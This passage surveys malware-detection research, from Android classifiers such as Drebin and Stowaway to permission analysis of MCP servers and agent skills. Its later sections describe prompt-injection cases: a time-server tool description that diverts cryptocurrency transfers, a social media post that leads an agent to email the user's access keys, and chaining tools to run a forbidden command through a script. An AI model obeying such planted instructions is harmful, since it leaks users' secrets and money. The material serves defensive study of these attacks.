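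Large language models may be less affected, since they don't need a labelled collection of apps from a particular period. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system in which several of them examine an app's behaviour as it runs, without any training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between roughly 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one conventional detector, trained on data from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a language model in a 2026 system was probably trained on a good deal of text about the malware of 2021. Even so, the system's detection rate had fallen to about 77% by 2021, partly because some malware did nothing suspicious while under observation.

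### What retraining can and cannot fix

Drebin's 2014 features have stayed useful for much longer than its weights. Daoudi and colleagues trained a new version of its SVM for each year from 2017 to 2019, with 15,892 malicious apps and at least 175,000 benign ones per year. They tested each version on other apps from the same year and got F1 scores of 0.93, 0.93 and 0.98, about as good as on a close copy of the original collection.

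They also found that a feature set about a thousand times smaller did nearly as well as the full one. Most of the features in the full set are component names and network addresses, and a model that relies on these is likely to do badly on other collections of apps. Pendlebury and colleagues point to a related weakness of linear SVMs, which tend to put too much weight on the few features that work best in the training data. If apps stop using those features, the model loses much of its ability to detect malware.

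Retraining needs fresh labels, and somebody has to produce them. One way to economise is active learning, in which analysts label only the apps that the model finds hardest to classify. For Drebin these are the ones closest to the hyperplane. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained their 2014 model every month through 2015 and 2016 with different numbers of new labels:

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | F1 |
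|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

The first few hundred labels improve the score most. The study cites an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 709 labels would take about nine days and 71,988 would take about 900. Even unlimited labels raised the score only to 0.82, compared with 0.91 on the random split, evidently because some of each month's malware was unlike anything from earlier months.

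Retraining on a fixed schedule may also waste effort when the incoming files are changing little. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports 400 experiments, on malware in general, that compared never retraining, retraining periodically, and retraining only when a statistical test detected a change in the incoming files. The third policy was far more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining periodically.

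Over longer periods, monthly updates slow the decline but don't stop it. Kamol and colleagues tested a 2023 active-learning method with 400 new labels a month. On static features, its score still fell from 96 out of 100 for 2014 to 87 for 2016 and 2017, and to 71 for 2018 to 2025. A model that isn't updated does far worse.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) report the most demanding recent test in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They updated ten Android classifiers, including Drebin, every month and tracked them for 30 months, up to December 2024. One app in ten was malicious, and each app was dated by when it appeared in the store. Every classifier's F1 score trended downward, whether it was updated with 50, 100, 200 or 400 labels a month. For scale, they cite the security company Kaspersky's count of 815,735 new malicious installation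 packages in 2025, or roughly 68,000 a month.

An alternative to labelling more apps is to have the classifier abstain when its confidence is low and send those apps to a human. This raised Drebin's F1 to 0.72 in the earlier study, but it put more than 10,000 apps in quarantine. Herzog and colleagues allowed at most a few hundred abstentions a month and found that most classifiers' scores on the remaining apps went down. The classifiers often had high confidence in their wrong answers. One method relies on misclassified apps being unlike anything in its training data, but many of them looked typical of that data.

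### How much depends on the collection

The size of the decline varies widely between collections of apps, and some of that variation has little to do with malware. Herzog and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on three other collections and found a mild monthly decline on one and none on the other two.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested Drebin and four other detectors on two collections of apps that both cover 2014 to 2018 and preserve chronological order. All five scored consistently higher on one collection than on the other. The easier collection counted an app as malicious only if 15 scanners agreed, while the harder one required four. A high threshold leaves out malware that scanners have trouble detecting. The easier collection also took its benign apps from Google Play and its malware from elsewhere, whereas the harder one took both from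 the same stores. A detector could therefore do well on the easier collection partly by recognising where an app came from.

The dates assigned to apps can also be unreliable. Many studies, including those by Pendlebury and colleagues and by Arp, date an app by a timestamp inside its code. Attackers can change that timestamp, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Even a correct timestamp shows only when the app was built, and old malware often reappears in stores years later. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend using the date on which the store published the app. They also warn of "temporal luck", where a detector looks good because the test period happened to be easy.

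There is no single figure for how fast a Drebin-style detector decays, but one trained years ago will miss most current malware. A detector trained on recent data can do very well on malware from the same period, and it then needs a steady supply of labels to stay useful.

### A detector for a young marketplace

No marketplace for agent tools has existed long enough for anyone to measure a decline in accuracy over several years. OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves, appeared only in November 2025. The closest Android parallel is probably Drebin at the start of 2011, when it had one year of data and 413 malicious samples. It then detected 38% of the next year's malware, its worst result. Liu and colleagues' collection of agent skills from January 2026 contains 157 confirmed malicious ones. A detector trained on that collection would start with fewer malicious examples than Drebin had, although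 its detection rate could differ because skills are not apps.

A high score on a random split of such a collection would be weak evidence that the detector works. A better test would train the detector on the earliest months and score it on each later month separately, with malicious and benign items from the same marketplace and in realistic proportions. It should also remove copies, because when many skills come from one template, near-copies could easily end up in both the training and test data. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents a way to update malware detectors using their own predictions as labels, used deduplicated versions of two Android collections because duplicates can distort results.

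The detector's operators should budget for labelling from the start. The family experiments suggest that the first ten or so samples of a new attack help a lot. The detector may well miss those samples, so they will have to come from user reports, sandbox tests or manual review. Reviewers should also check a random selection of the items the detector passes, because a falling detection rate triggers no alarm.

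## What would the same features be in an agent's tools?

Drebin's code features carry over to agent tools fairly well, but its permission features do not, because most agent tools lack an enforced list of permissions that a classifier could read. The table lists Drebin's eight feature sets and how closely each matches its equivalent in agent tools. "Close" means that a program can extract the equivalent before anyone runs the tool, and that the equivalent means roughly what the original feature means on Android. "Loose" means that one of these conditions fails.

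| Drebin's feature set | Nearest equivalent in agent tools | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Nothing standard | None | Neither skills nor MCP servers have to declare hardware |
| Requested permissions | OAuth scopes, a server's list of tools, a skill's pre-approval list | Loose | Scopes can vary by request, and the two lists limit nothing |
| App components | Names of servers, tools and script files | Close | The model also reads tool names when choosing a tool |
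| Filtered intents | A skill's description of when to use it | Loose | The model decides whether the description applies |
| Restricted API calls | Calls to an online service that require a scope | Loose | No permission guards calls on the user's own machine |
| Used permissions | Access inferred from the code | Loose | No official list links calls to permissions |
| Suspicious API calls | Calls that touch files, the network, processes or credentials | Close | The code comes in many languages and may be out of reach |
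| Network addresses | Addresses in code, settings and instructions | Close | The model can supply other addresses at run time |

For scopes, MCP relies on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an online account. Suppose an agent holds a token with the scope files:read and tries to change a file. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server should refuse and name the required scope, files:write. The agent can then ask the user for a token that includes it. But the server may determine the necessary scopes from the details of each request and doesn't have to publish them all in advance, so anyone who inspects the server beforehand may see only some of them.

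Most servers have no scopes to inspect. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from environment variables, which are settings given to a program when it starts. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located 7,973 live remote servers and checked how each one controls access. About 30% used OAuth, 29% used fixed keys or tokens, and 41% let anyone call their tools. Scopes could therefore supply features for at most 30% of these servers.

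API calls are a better match. Drebin looks for Runtime.exec(), which an Android app uses to run an external command, and subprocess.run() does the same job in a Python server. Finding such calls takes more work than on Android, where apps arrive in one compiled format. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, collected 10,121 MCP servers, of which 57% contained TypeScript, 44% Python and 6% JavaScript. They could not find the code that implements 11% of the 90,200 tools on these servers. An analyser that handles only some languages will miss many of these calls. The analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers in a small collection of vulnerable servers.

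### Sensitive calls in 2,562 MCP servers

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, counted how many servers contain sensitive API calls. They downloaded the source code of 2,562 servers listed on MCP Market, a directory of MCP servers. Their program parsed the code and compared each call with a list of sensitive ones, falling back on text patterns where the parsing failed. It skipped the code of third-party libraries. They sorted the calls by the kind of resource involved:

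| Resource | Example of a call | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | connect() | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as processes and settings | subprocess.call() | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | open() | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | malloc() | 25 | 1% |

The study describes all of these servers as affected by a "threat", which is too strong. A server that connects an agent to an online service needs the network. One of the servers that Li and colleagues examined closely publishes blog posts by running commands in git, a program for managing versions of files, so it needs to start processes and copy files. These calls are dangerous here because the server doesn't check its input properly, so an attacker could slip in other commands. A blog publisher that did check its input properly could make the same calls, so a list of calls can't distinguish the two.

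Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers make more use of dangerous calls. They report 1,837 calls for servers with ten or fewer stars on GitHub, the site that hosts their code, and far fewer for every other group. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they must count servers and not calls. The least popular group has the largest total because most servers belong to it. As shares of each group, the same figures point the other way:

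| GitHub stars | Servers | With network calls | With system calls | With file calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular servers are likely to have more code than others, and a longer program has more chances to contain at least one call of each kind. The popular ones are probably not written more recklessly. Program size is therefore a problem for any classifier that, like Drebin, records only whether a call occurs, because some of what it learns may reflect size.

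### AgentBound: Android-style manifests for MCP servers

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) started from Android's permissions rather than code. They took 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature and matched each to the Android permissions it would need. A personal assistant, for example, needs the internet, the calendar, notifications and storage. They then compared the resulting list with macOS's permission system, dropped items that make sense only on a phone, such as body sensors, and merged similar ones. Finally, they added access that desktop programs need, including environment variables, processes and the clipboard.

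This left 18 capabilities, such as reading files, running commands and making outgoing network connections. An AgentBound manifest lists the ones a server requires. As a feature vector, the manifest would have 18 entries, compared with about 545,000 for Drebin.

Existing servers have no such manifest, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write them for 296 of the most popular servers on PulseMCP, another directory. For each server, one model wrote five drafts from the code and documentation, and a second model merged them. Of these servers, 83% needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote files.

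These shares are well above those of Li and colleagues. Even among Li's 221 servers with more than 100 stars, only 54% had network calls and 56% had file calls. The two collections differ, but the extraction methods probably also contribute to the gap. A language model can detect that an unfamiliar library makes network calls, whereas a fixed list can only match the calls it contains. Different extractors could therefore give the same server different features, and a classifier trained on one extractor's output shouldn't be used with the other's.

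The paper's headline figure for the accuracy of the generated manifests is 80.9%, which is based on very few answers. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether they were correct. About three-quarters never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the figure appears to be 17 out of 21. One developer objected that the server only connected to online services and didn't need to read files. Another wanted access limited to particular environment variables.

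Two of the researchers also wrote their own manifests for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96%), but many of those decisions were easy, since few servers use a camera or Bluetooth. The generator left out 23 capabilities that the researchers had listed and added six that they had not. The paper reports that 94% of the generated entries were right, so six wrong entries would mean about 94 right ones. In that case, the generator found about 80% of the capabilities on the researchers' lists, not the 96% the paper reports.

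### What enforcement stopped

AgentBound can also enforce its manifests. It runs each server in a container, an isolated environment that initially gives the server no access to the user's files, network or settings. The manifest determines which kinds of access the server may request, and the user then approves a specific folder or web address. The container blocks any other access. Running a server this way added a few hundred milliseconds to its startup and, on average, less than one millisecond to each later operation.

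Bühler and colleagues first built a server that steals the user's private login key. Without the container, the server read the key and sent it away. Blocking the network stopped it from sending the key, and blocking the files too stopped it from reading the key.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks on eight, blocked some of those on a ninth and failed on five. It stopped a Google Maps server that secretly replaced Google's address with a numeric one, because the container allowed connections only to Google's address. It failed on a server that tells the time, whose tool description instructed the model to send any cryptocurrency transfers through a stranger's account. A different tool, which was permitted to make transfers, would have carried this out.

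All of these tests used honest manifests. Bühler and colleagues generated the manifests for the four servers in the first collection from the servers' original, harmless versions, and wrote those for the second collection by hand. A real attacker would also write the manifest, and could declare whatever access the attack needed. The user would then have to notice that something was wrong.

### Where the translation fails

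Drebin's features would also fail to detect the time server, because its attack is an English sentence and the code behind it can be entirely ordinary. On Android, an app's description doesn't cause anything to happen, but an agent's model chooses its tools by reading their descriptions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol doesn't check this text. Even the description of a single input field can contain instructions, and a skill consists mainly of them.

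A classifier could use words from these texts as features, although an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways. Some harmful instructions are not in the package. Errico and colleagues give the example of a support ticket in which a customer asks for help and also tells the agent to upload the company's logs to a certain website. An agent that reads the ticket may do so, and inspecting its tools would not have revealed the instruction.

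A shell, a program that runs typed commands, causes a different problem. A tool with unrestricted access to one can read files, go online and start other programs, so the single feature "runs commands" covers most of the others. When Bühler and colleagues generated manifests with Android's own permissions, a few servers seemed to need access to text messages or the camera because they ran commands that controlled a phone plugged into the computer.

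Android contains this problem better because an app's permissions normally apply to the commands it runs. Most agents have no comparable limit on a shell. Pirch and colleagues add that an ordinary operating system sends nearly every attempt to read a file through one system call, which makes these attempts easy to monitor. Agents have no such single point, and a skill may read the same file with any of several commands. A cautious extractor could assume that every tool with a shell has all the other capabilities, but then all those tools would look alike.

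With a remote server, there may be no code to extract features from. A client sees only the server's address, its access rules and the names, descriptions and input formats of its tools. The operator may publish source code, but a client can't easily tell whether the server is running that version. Two of the three close matches in the table therefore provide very little information about these servers, because the client can't see suspicious calls and the only address it is certain to know is the server's own.

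Lastly, a set of harmless tools can be dangerous together. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as the command to delete files. An attacker can use the first tool to save the forbidden command in a script and the second to run the script. Neither tool's code calls the other, so ordinary program analysis finds no connection between them. In a sample of 100 servers, Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 attacks that used a sequence of tools. None of the 19 worked when they tried only the last tool in the sequence.

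The tools don't have to come from the same server. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe a user who asks an agent for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains instructions for any AI that reads it. The agent follows them by opening a local file that contains the user's access keys and emailing it to the attacker. It uses three legitimate tools, one to fetch posts, one to read files and one to send email. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found that 1,062 of them, on 370 servers, could play a part in such an attack.

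### Combinations that a weighted sum cannot express

Arp and colleagues also considered combinations of features when they designed Drebin. They mention that an app with access to both location and the network can send the user's location to an attacker. A weighted sum can represent one such combination. If each of the two features has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the classifier flags only apps that have both.

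This also works for three features. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. A sum with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5 flags exactly the agents that have all three.

The difficulty begins when a feature should count in one combination but not in another. Consider four invented tools and the verdicts that a reviewer might want:

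- A backup tool can read credentials and use the network, so it could send the user's passwords away. The classifier should flag it.
- A bug fixer reads reports from strangers and has a shell, so a stranger might get it to run commands. The classifier should flag this one too.
- An offline mail reader uses the owner's key to decrypt messages from strangers. It has credentials and untrusted input but can't send anything or run commands, so it should pass.
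- A build tool downloads fixed components from a trusted source and runs commands on them in a container without any secrets. It has network access and a shell, and it should pass.

Some reviewers would be stricter about the build tool. But if these are the right verdicts, no weighted sum can produce all four.

To prove it, let c, n, u and s be the weights for credentials, network access, untrusted input and a shell, and let t be the threshold. The classifier flags a tool if its sum is greater than t. The four verdicts then require:

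| Tool | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Backup tool | Flag | c + n > t |
| Bug fixer | Flag | u + s > t |
| Offline mail reader | Pass | c + u ≤ t |
| Build tool | Pass | n + s ≤ t |

Adding the first two conditions gives c + n + u + s > 2t, and adding the last two gives c + u + n + s ≤ 2t. The left-hand sides are equal, so these inequalities contradict each other. No weights and threshold can therefore satisfy all the conditions, even if some weights are negative.

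Any other features that all four tools share add the same amount to every sum, which only shifts the threshold. If the tools differ in some other way, such as by name, a classifier could get all four right by memorising that difference, but this wouldn't help it classify another backup tool.

A sum can get three of the four right. With c = 0, u = 0, n = 2, s = 2 and t = 1, it correctly flags the backup tool and the bug fixer, which score 2 each, and passes the mail reader, which scores 0. But it wrongly flags the build tool, which scores 4. This mistake is also the classifier's most confident classification, and more training data of the same kind would not correct it.

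### Pair features and their cost

Adding pair features solves this problem. A pair feature is 1 if a tool has both features in the pair and 0 otherwise. For example, the pairs "credentials and network" and "untrusted input and shell" could each have a weight of 1, with every other weight at 0 and the threshold at 0.5. The backup tool and the bug fixer would then score 1 and the other two would score 0, so all four verdicts would be right. The classifier is still a weighted sum, so users can still see which features led to a verdict. A warning that a tool can read credentials and use the network is arguably more useful than a warning about either ability alone.

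The drawback of pair features is their number, since d features make d(d − 1)/2 pairs. AgentBound's 18 capabilities make 153 pairs, which is manageable. Drebin's 545,000 features would make about 149 billion, although most of these pairs would never occur in an app. Pair features are therefore practical for a short list of capabilities but not for every name and address in a package.

Even 153 pairs need a lot of training data, because a pair is never more common than the rarer of its two features and is often much less common. Suppose that 20% of malicious skills take in untrusted input, 10% have a shell, and the two are unrelated. Only 2% would have both, or about three of the 157 confirmed malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection. That is too few to learn a reliable weight from. With this little data, it is probably better for people to choose a handful of pairs they already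 consider dangerous and use training only to set the weights. This is a compromise between Drebin's learned weights and Kirin's hand-written rules.

Pair features can also be calculated for a whole session by counting a feature as present if any loaded tool has it. Suppose a user loads the offline mail reader and the build tool together. Each passed its own check with a score of 0, but together they have credentials, network access, untrusted input and a shell, so both dangerous pairs are present and the session scores 2. A message from a stranger could lead the agent to run a command or send out the user's key.

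A marketplace that examines one package at a time can't catch dangerous combinations of tools, because it can't tell what else the user will load. The program that runs the agent has the full list, but it needs reliable information about every tool. Model Context Protocol quotes a suggestion that tools carry labels for three properties: reading private data, taking in untrusted content, and being able to send data out. The program could then block any chain of actions that combines all three. Several open proposals for the protocol would define such labels.

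## What does the gap between declared and used permissions show?

On platforms that enforce declarations, a mismatch between the permissions a package declares and those it uses usually means the developer asked for more than they needed, and it is a weak sign of malice. The sign is even weaker for agent skills, because their closest equivalent to a permission list does not limit what a skill can do.

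### Two differences between two sets

Let D be the set of permissions that a package declares and U the set that its code or behaviour requires. Comparing them gives two differences:

- D \ U contains the permissions that the package declares but does not use. If the platform grants whatever a package declares, this is over-privilege.
- U \ D contains the permissions that the package uses but does not declare. This is under-declaration.

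A package can have both over-privilege and under-declaration. Suppose a flashlight app declares permissions for the camera and contacts, but its code uses the camera and location. The unused contacts permission is over-privilege, and the missing location permission is under-declaration.

An analyser can read the declared permissions (D) from the manifest, but it has to estimate the used permissions (U). If an app declares the contacts permission and the analyser misses the code that uses it, the analyser will report over-privilege where there is none. If the app reads the location without declaring that permission and the analyser misses the code, the under-declaration will go unnoticed. Counting code that never runs has the opposite effects, hiding over-privilege and exaggerating under-declaration.

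### How Stowaway measured over-privilege

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) presents Stowaway, a static analysis tool that compares the permissions an Android app requests with those it appears to need. This comparison requires a map from Android's functions to the permissions each one needs. The official documentation for Android 2.2 gave the requirements of only 78 functions, and six of those entries did not match Android's behavior. One of the six named a permission that doesn't exist, which five of the 900 apps in the main analysis requested.

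Felt and colleagues therefore built the map by experiment. They modified Android to log every permission check, then called its functions and recorded which checks occurred. An automatic test generator tried sequences of calls, using the results of successful calls as inputs for others, and covered 60% of the functions. Many of the rest needed particular inputs or a particular order of calls, so the researchers wrote a second generator whose tests a person could edit. This raised coverage to 85%. Finally, they checked the map by running the tests for protected functions with and without the permission. An entry was correct if the call succeeded only with the permission. The finished map listed 1,259 functions that check permissions, sixteen times as many as the documentation.

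Stowaway disassembles an app and looks up the permissions for the functions the app calls, the shared data it reads and the system messages it sends or receives. When Stowaway can't determine what an app does with some shared data, it counts every permission associated with that data as needed. The resulting set is meant to be the largest the app could need, and any permission requested beyond it counts as over-privilege.

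Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 apps (36%) as over-privileged. The apps came from Google's store in October 2010. The tool could not always handle reflection, in which a program works out a function's name while running. It flagged 33% of the 795 apps where reflection caused no problem and 53% of the other 105, partly because it missed some legitimate uses of permissions. The researchers also checked a separate sample of 40 apps by hand. Stowaway flagged 18 of them, and 17 of those were over-privileged.

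Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could fully analyse, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had at most four. Much of this excess came from developers' confusion. For instance, an app can take a photo through the phone's own camera app, and then only the camera app needs the permission. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% took photos this way. Other developers followed wrong advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had needed for testing. Some may have requested too many on purpose, because Android would not automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version.

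Stowaway's map of functions to permissions is now badly out of date. Solanki and colleagues list six later attempts to build such a map, and none covers a version newer than Android 7.1, from 2016. They report that this research has stagnated while Android's code and its set of permissions have grown.

### An undeclared permission as a sign of a root exploit

Android checks permissions in a system process outside the app, so an app can't simply skip the check. A call that needs an undeclared permission should fail, and an honest developer would normally notice the failure during testing. Arp and colleagues therefore took such calls as a sign of malicious behaviour. They suggested that the app might be using a root exploit, an attack on a flaw in Android that gives it administrator control of the phone, so that it no longer needs the permission.

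An undeclared use can also have an innocent explanation. The call may be in code that never runs, or in a library that the developer shares with another app that does have the permission. An undeclared use is a good reason to examine an app, but it doesn't prove an exploit.

Drebin has no feature for permissions that an app uses without requesting them, because its "used permissions" include only requested ones. Such use appears only indirectly, when an app contains a restricted API call but doesn't request the permission for it. The published weights suggest that Drebin recognised known root exploits by other features. DroidKungFu and GingerMaster, two of the large malware families, try to gain administrator control. The top five features for each family include system/bin/su, the location of a program that runs commands as administrator, but no restricted API calls.

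### Does the gap point to malware?

Malware can do damage even when it uses exactly the permissions it declares. The FakeInstaller family requested permission to send text messages and then sent them. If it had not requested the permission, Android would have blocked the messages.

Over-privilege is also too common among ordinary apps to be a useful sign of malware. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 items were malicious. If those items are apps and 36% of the benign ones have an unused permission, as Stowaway's results suggest, a detector that flags every app with an unused permission will flag 342 benign apps. Even if it also flags all 50 malicious apps, its precision will be only 13%.

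Drebin's evaluation offers some indirect evidence. For each of the 20 largest malware families, Arp and colleagues identified the five features that contributed most to detection and noted which feature sets they came from:

| Feature set | Families with a top-five feature from this set |
|---|---|
| Requested permissions | 20 |
| Suspicious API calls | 15 |
| Network addresses | 10 |
| App components | 7 |
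| Filtered intents | 5 |
| Hardware components | 4 |
| Restricted API calls | 2 |
| Used permissions | 1 |

The table covers only the top five features, and Drebin's learning method splits weight between features that tend to occur together, so the table can't show that requests matter much more than use. A used permission never occurs without the matching request and a restricted call, so it could carry useful information and still have a small weight. Arp and colleagues concluded that all eight sets are necessary because each appears at least once, but a feature can rank highly even when others could replace it. Training Drebin with and without each set and comparing the detection rates would show whether each one is needed.

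The table also treats each set separately, whereas over-privilege is a relation between requested and used permissions. Drebin's weighted sum can represent that relation. For a given permission, let r be 1 if the app requests it and u be 1 if the app both requests and uses it. The two features add

wᵣ · r + wᵤ · u

to the score. An unused request adds wᵣ, and a request with use adds wᵣ + wᵤ. If wᵤ is negative, the unused request looks more suspicious.

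In the example from Melis and colleagues in the section on Drebin's scores, both weights for SEND_SMS were positive, so visible use made an app look worse. But the frequencies in the same table suggest that a request without visible use is the stronger sign of malware. About 53.9% of the malware requested SEND_SMS and 44.8% used it, which leaves 9.1% that requested it without visible use. For benign apps the figures were 3.2% and 3.1%, which leaves 0.1%. An unused request was therefore dozens of times more common in malware than in benign apps, while a request with visible use was about 14 times more common. This comparison assumes that the study defined used permissions as Drebin does, and the 0.1% is sensitive to rounding. One possible reason for the difference is that malware hides its calls, so the analyser missed some permissions that were in use.

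A specific sensitive permission that is declared but unused may be a useful clue, even though the existence of a gap alone is not. A classifier should record which permissions are unused instead of counting them.

### What agent skills can do and what they declare

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, made a similar comparison for 6,309 agent skills, 3,947 from skillsmp.com and 2,362 from ClawHub. They scanned the skills in July and August 2026, leaving out the most popular ones, which already get a lot of scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone uses. Their figures are therefore not estimates for whole marketplaces. One publisher supplied 266 of the skills.

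A language model read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities for which it found evidence:

| Capability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Accessing credentials | 13% |

Seven in ten skills had at least one capability that the researchers classed as elevated. Credentials and network access, one of the dangerous pairs in the previous section, occurred together in 397 skills (6%). All three parts of the "lethal trifecta" were present in 628 (10%).

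Few authors declared any of this. Pandey and colleagues could parse the headers of 6,061 skills, and only 770 of these (13%) had a pre-approval list, the optional list of tools that may run without asking the user. The researchers compared each list with the capabilities they had inferred, using five kinds of access that both could express. Credentials were not among them, because the list has no entry for credentials. The results were:

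| Comparison of list and capabilities | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| They match | 166 | 22% |
| The list only leaves things out | 300 | 39% |
| The list only includes unneeded access | 147 | 19% |
| The list does both | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 lists (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39%) overstated it. Authors tended to leave out shell commands and network access, and to include file reading that the skill didn't need.

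The two marketplaces differed so much that the combined figure of 59% describes neither:

| | ClawHub | skillsmp.com |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with a readable header | 2,196 | 3,865 |
| Skills with a pre-approval list | 388 (17.7%) | 382 (9.9%) |
| Share of lists that understate | 88% | 31% |

About three-quarters of the lists that understated permissions came from ClawHub. Based on the published totals, anywhere from about 26% to 69% of the lists on skillsmp.com could be overstated, so understating may not be the more common error there. Skills on ClawHub were more likely to include a list, but those lists were much less likely to cover everything the skill could do.

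### Why skill authors leave things out

Android studies typically find that developers request too many permissions. Pandey and colleagues attribute the opposite pattern in agent skills, where developers declare too few tools, to the way the pre-approval list works. On Android, a call fails if the app lacks the required permission, whereas a tool missing from a skill's list still works, though the agent may have to ask the user first.

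The Agent Skills specification includes an example list that pre-approves reading files and running two command-line programs, git and jq. *Extend Claude with skills*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, includes a sample header that lists only Read and Grep, which open and search files. According to Pandey and colleagues, the list in Claude Code removes the permission prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. A skill with that sample header could still run a shell command if the user or their settings allowed it.

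Claude Code sets the actual limits through rules that allow a tool, require a prompt for it or deny it. It enforces these rules whatever tool calls the model makes, and deny rules always take precedence, according to Anthropic. The rules are part of the user's settings, so a skill's author can't be assumed to know them, and they don't help in judging whether the author's list is honest.

If leaving a tool off the list does no harm, "understating" may be too harsh a word. For example, a skill might read files constantly and occasionally publish changes with a shell command. Its author might pre-approve file reading but leave out the shell so that the user can check each command before it runs. The study counts this sensible use of the list as understating. The overall pattern fits this explanation, since authors most often left out the shell and the network, which are more dangerous than reading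 files. Pandey and colleagues suggest instead that authors can easily name file reading but overlook less concrete abilities, and both explanations could be true.

An overlong list is the more serious error in practice, because it lets the agent use tools that the skill doesn't need without asking the user. For example, a skill that only formats text might pre-approve every shell command. If hidden instructions in a document then led the agent to run one, the user might get no chance to refuse. A reviewer who wants to reduce harm should probably start with the 304 lists that overstate, even though more lists (457) understate.

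### Broad access and malicious intent

Pandey and colleagues also gave each skill two separate scores. One was for signs of malicious intent, and the other was for exposure, which reflects how much damage the skill's access could do. They combined the results in one table:

| Exposure | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 |
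| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 |

If a marketplace flagged every skill with high or critical exposure as potentially malicious, it would catch 315 (93%) of the 338 suspicious or malicious skills, but it would also flag 1,306 (22%) of the benign ones. Only 19% of the flagged skills would be suspicious or malicious. Most of the others would be useful skills with broad access, such as one that deploys software and needs a shell, a network connection and a key. The 93% may be too high, because the same scanner produced both scores.

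"Malicious" here also includes skills openly published as hacking tools, which made up roughly a third of all skills with any sign of a threat. Security professionals use such tools legitimately, so whether a marketplace should accept them is a policy question.

The study does not report whether skills with inaccurate lists were more often malicious. The nearest evidence is that ClawHub's lists understated the permissions skills used far more often than skillsmp.com's did, yet 3.6% of ClawHub's skills showed signs of a threat, compared with 6.6% on skillsmp.com. This evidence is weak, because few skills had lists and the researchers sampled the two sites differently, but it does not suggest that under-declaration points to malice. Treating a missing list as a declaration of no access wouldn't help, because 87% of skills have no list, and almost every skill with a shell or a network connection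 would then count as under-declared.

The researchers have done only limited checking of the verdicts. They read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that had been rated benign and found no missed threats. This puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, which could still mean about 125 missed threats among the 5,971 skills rated benign. They had not finished reviewing the flagged skills, so they give no figure for precision. When they scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same verdict.

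Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, and the paper discloses this interest. No outside party has evaluated the scanner, and the company has not released the scan reports. The paper recommends that marketplaces or independent assessors derive a profile of each skill's capabilities from its files, which is close to what the scanner already does. The finding that only 770 skills had a pre-approval list is the most reliable, because it comes from reading headers alone. The finding that 59% of those lists understate what the skill can do depends entirely on the scanner's assessment of each skill.

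### Two ways of looking, two different gaps

Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox as well. An agent used each skill while the researchers recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic, and in most cases a different language model then assessed the record. Static analysis and sandbox execution flagged largely different skills:

| Flagged by | For malicious intent | For risky access |
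|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox execution only | 33 | 708 |

The two methods agreed on 11 of the 336 skills that at least one of them flagged for malicious intent, and on 978 of the 3,339 (29%) that at least one flagged for risky access.

Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because a file can refer to an outside software component that a short test never loads. Static analysis reported unvetted components in 703 skills, and sandbox execution reported them in one. The sandbox was better at showing effects that spread from one component to others, which it reported in 730 skills, compared with 526 for static analysis.

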